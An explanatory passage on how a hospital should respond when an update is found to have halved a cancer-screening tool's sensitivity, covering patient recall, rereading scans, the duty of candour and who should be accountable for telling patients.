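A hospital may discover a systematic fault in a tool long after the event. Suppose an update halved the sensitivity of the tool in the screening example, and nobody noticed until it had screened 10,000 women. It would have cleared 9,479 of them, including 36 with cancer instead of the usual 12.

The manufacturer's safety notice goes to hospitals, which then have to find the patients. They can do this only if they recorded which version of the tool read each scan. A hospital could run the corrected software on the old mammograms, which might find 24 of the 36 cancers within a day. A radiologist rereading all 9,479 mammograms could also find some of the other 12, but would need about 79 hours at 30 seconds each.

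If the hospital can reread the scans within a week, waiting to contact only the women who need tests spares thousands of others a fright and adds little risk. If rereading would take months, the hospital should write to all the women immediately, because a woman with a lump may be relying on her all-clear letter.

Women who have already been diagnosed are easy to forget because a recall can no longer help them medically. They and the families of women who have died perhaps have the strongest claim to an explanation, since without one they would never learn that a fault delayed treatment. In England, a legal duty of candour requires health providers to tell patients about unintended incidents that cause serious enough harm. It is less clear whether this duty covers a single miss within the tool's stated error rate.

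A hospital that discovers such a fault also has a financial reason to keep quiet, because every letter telling a patient about it could lead to a claim. Duke-Margolis (2026) writes that health systems have ethical and legal obligations to identify and manage risks to patients, and calls for clear rules on who is accountable for those risks. The rules should name someone outside the department that bought the tool to decide when patients must be told.
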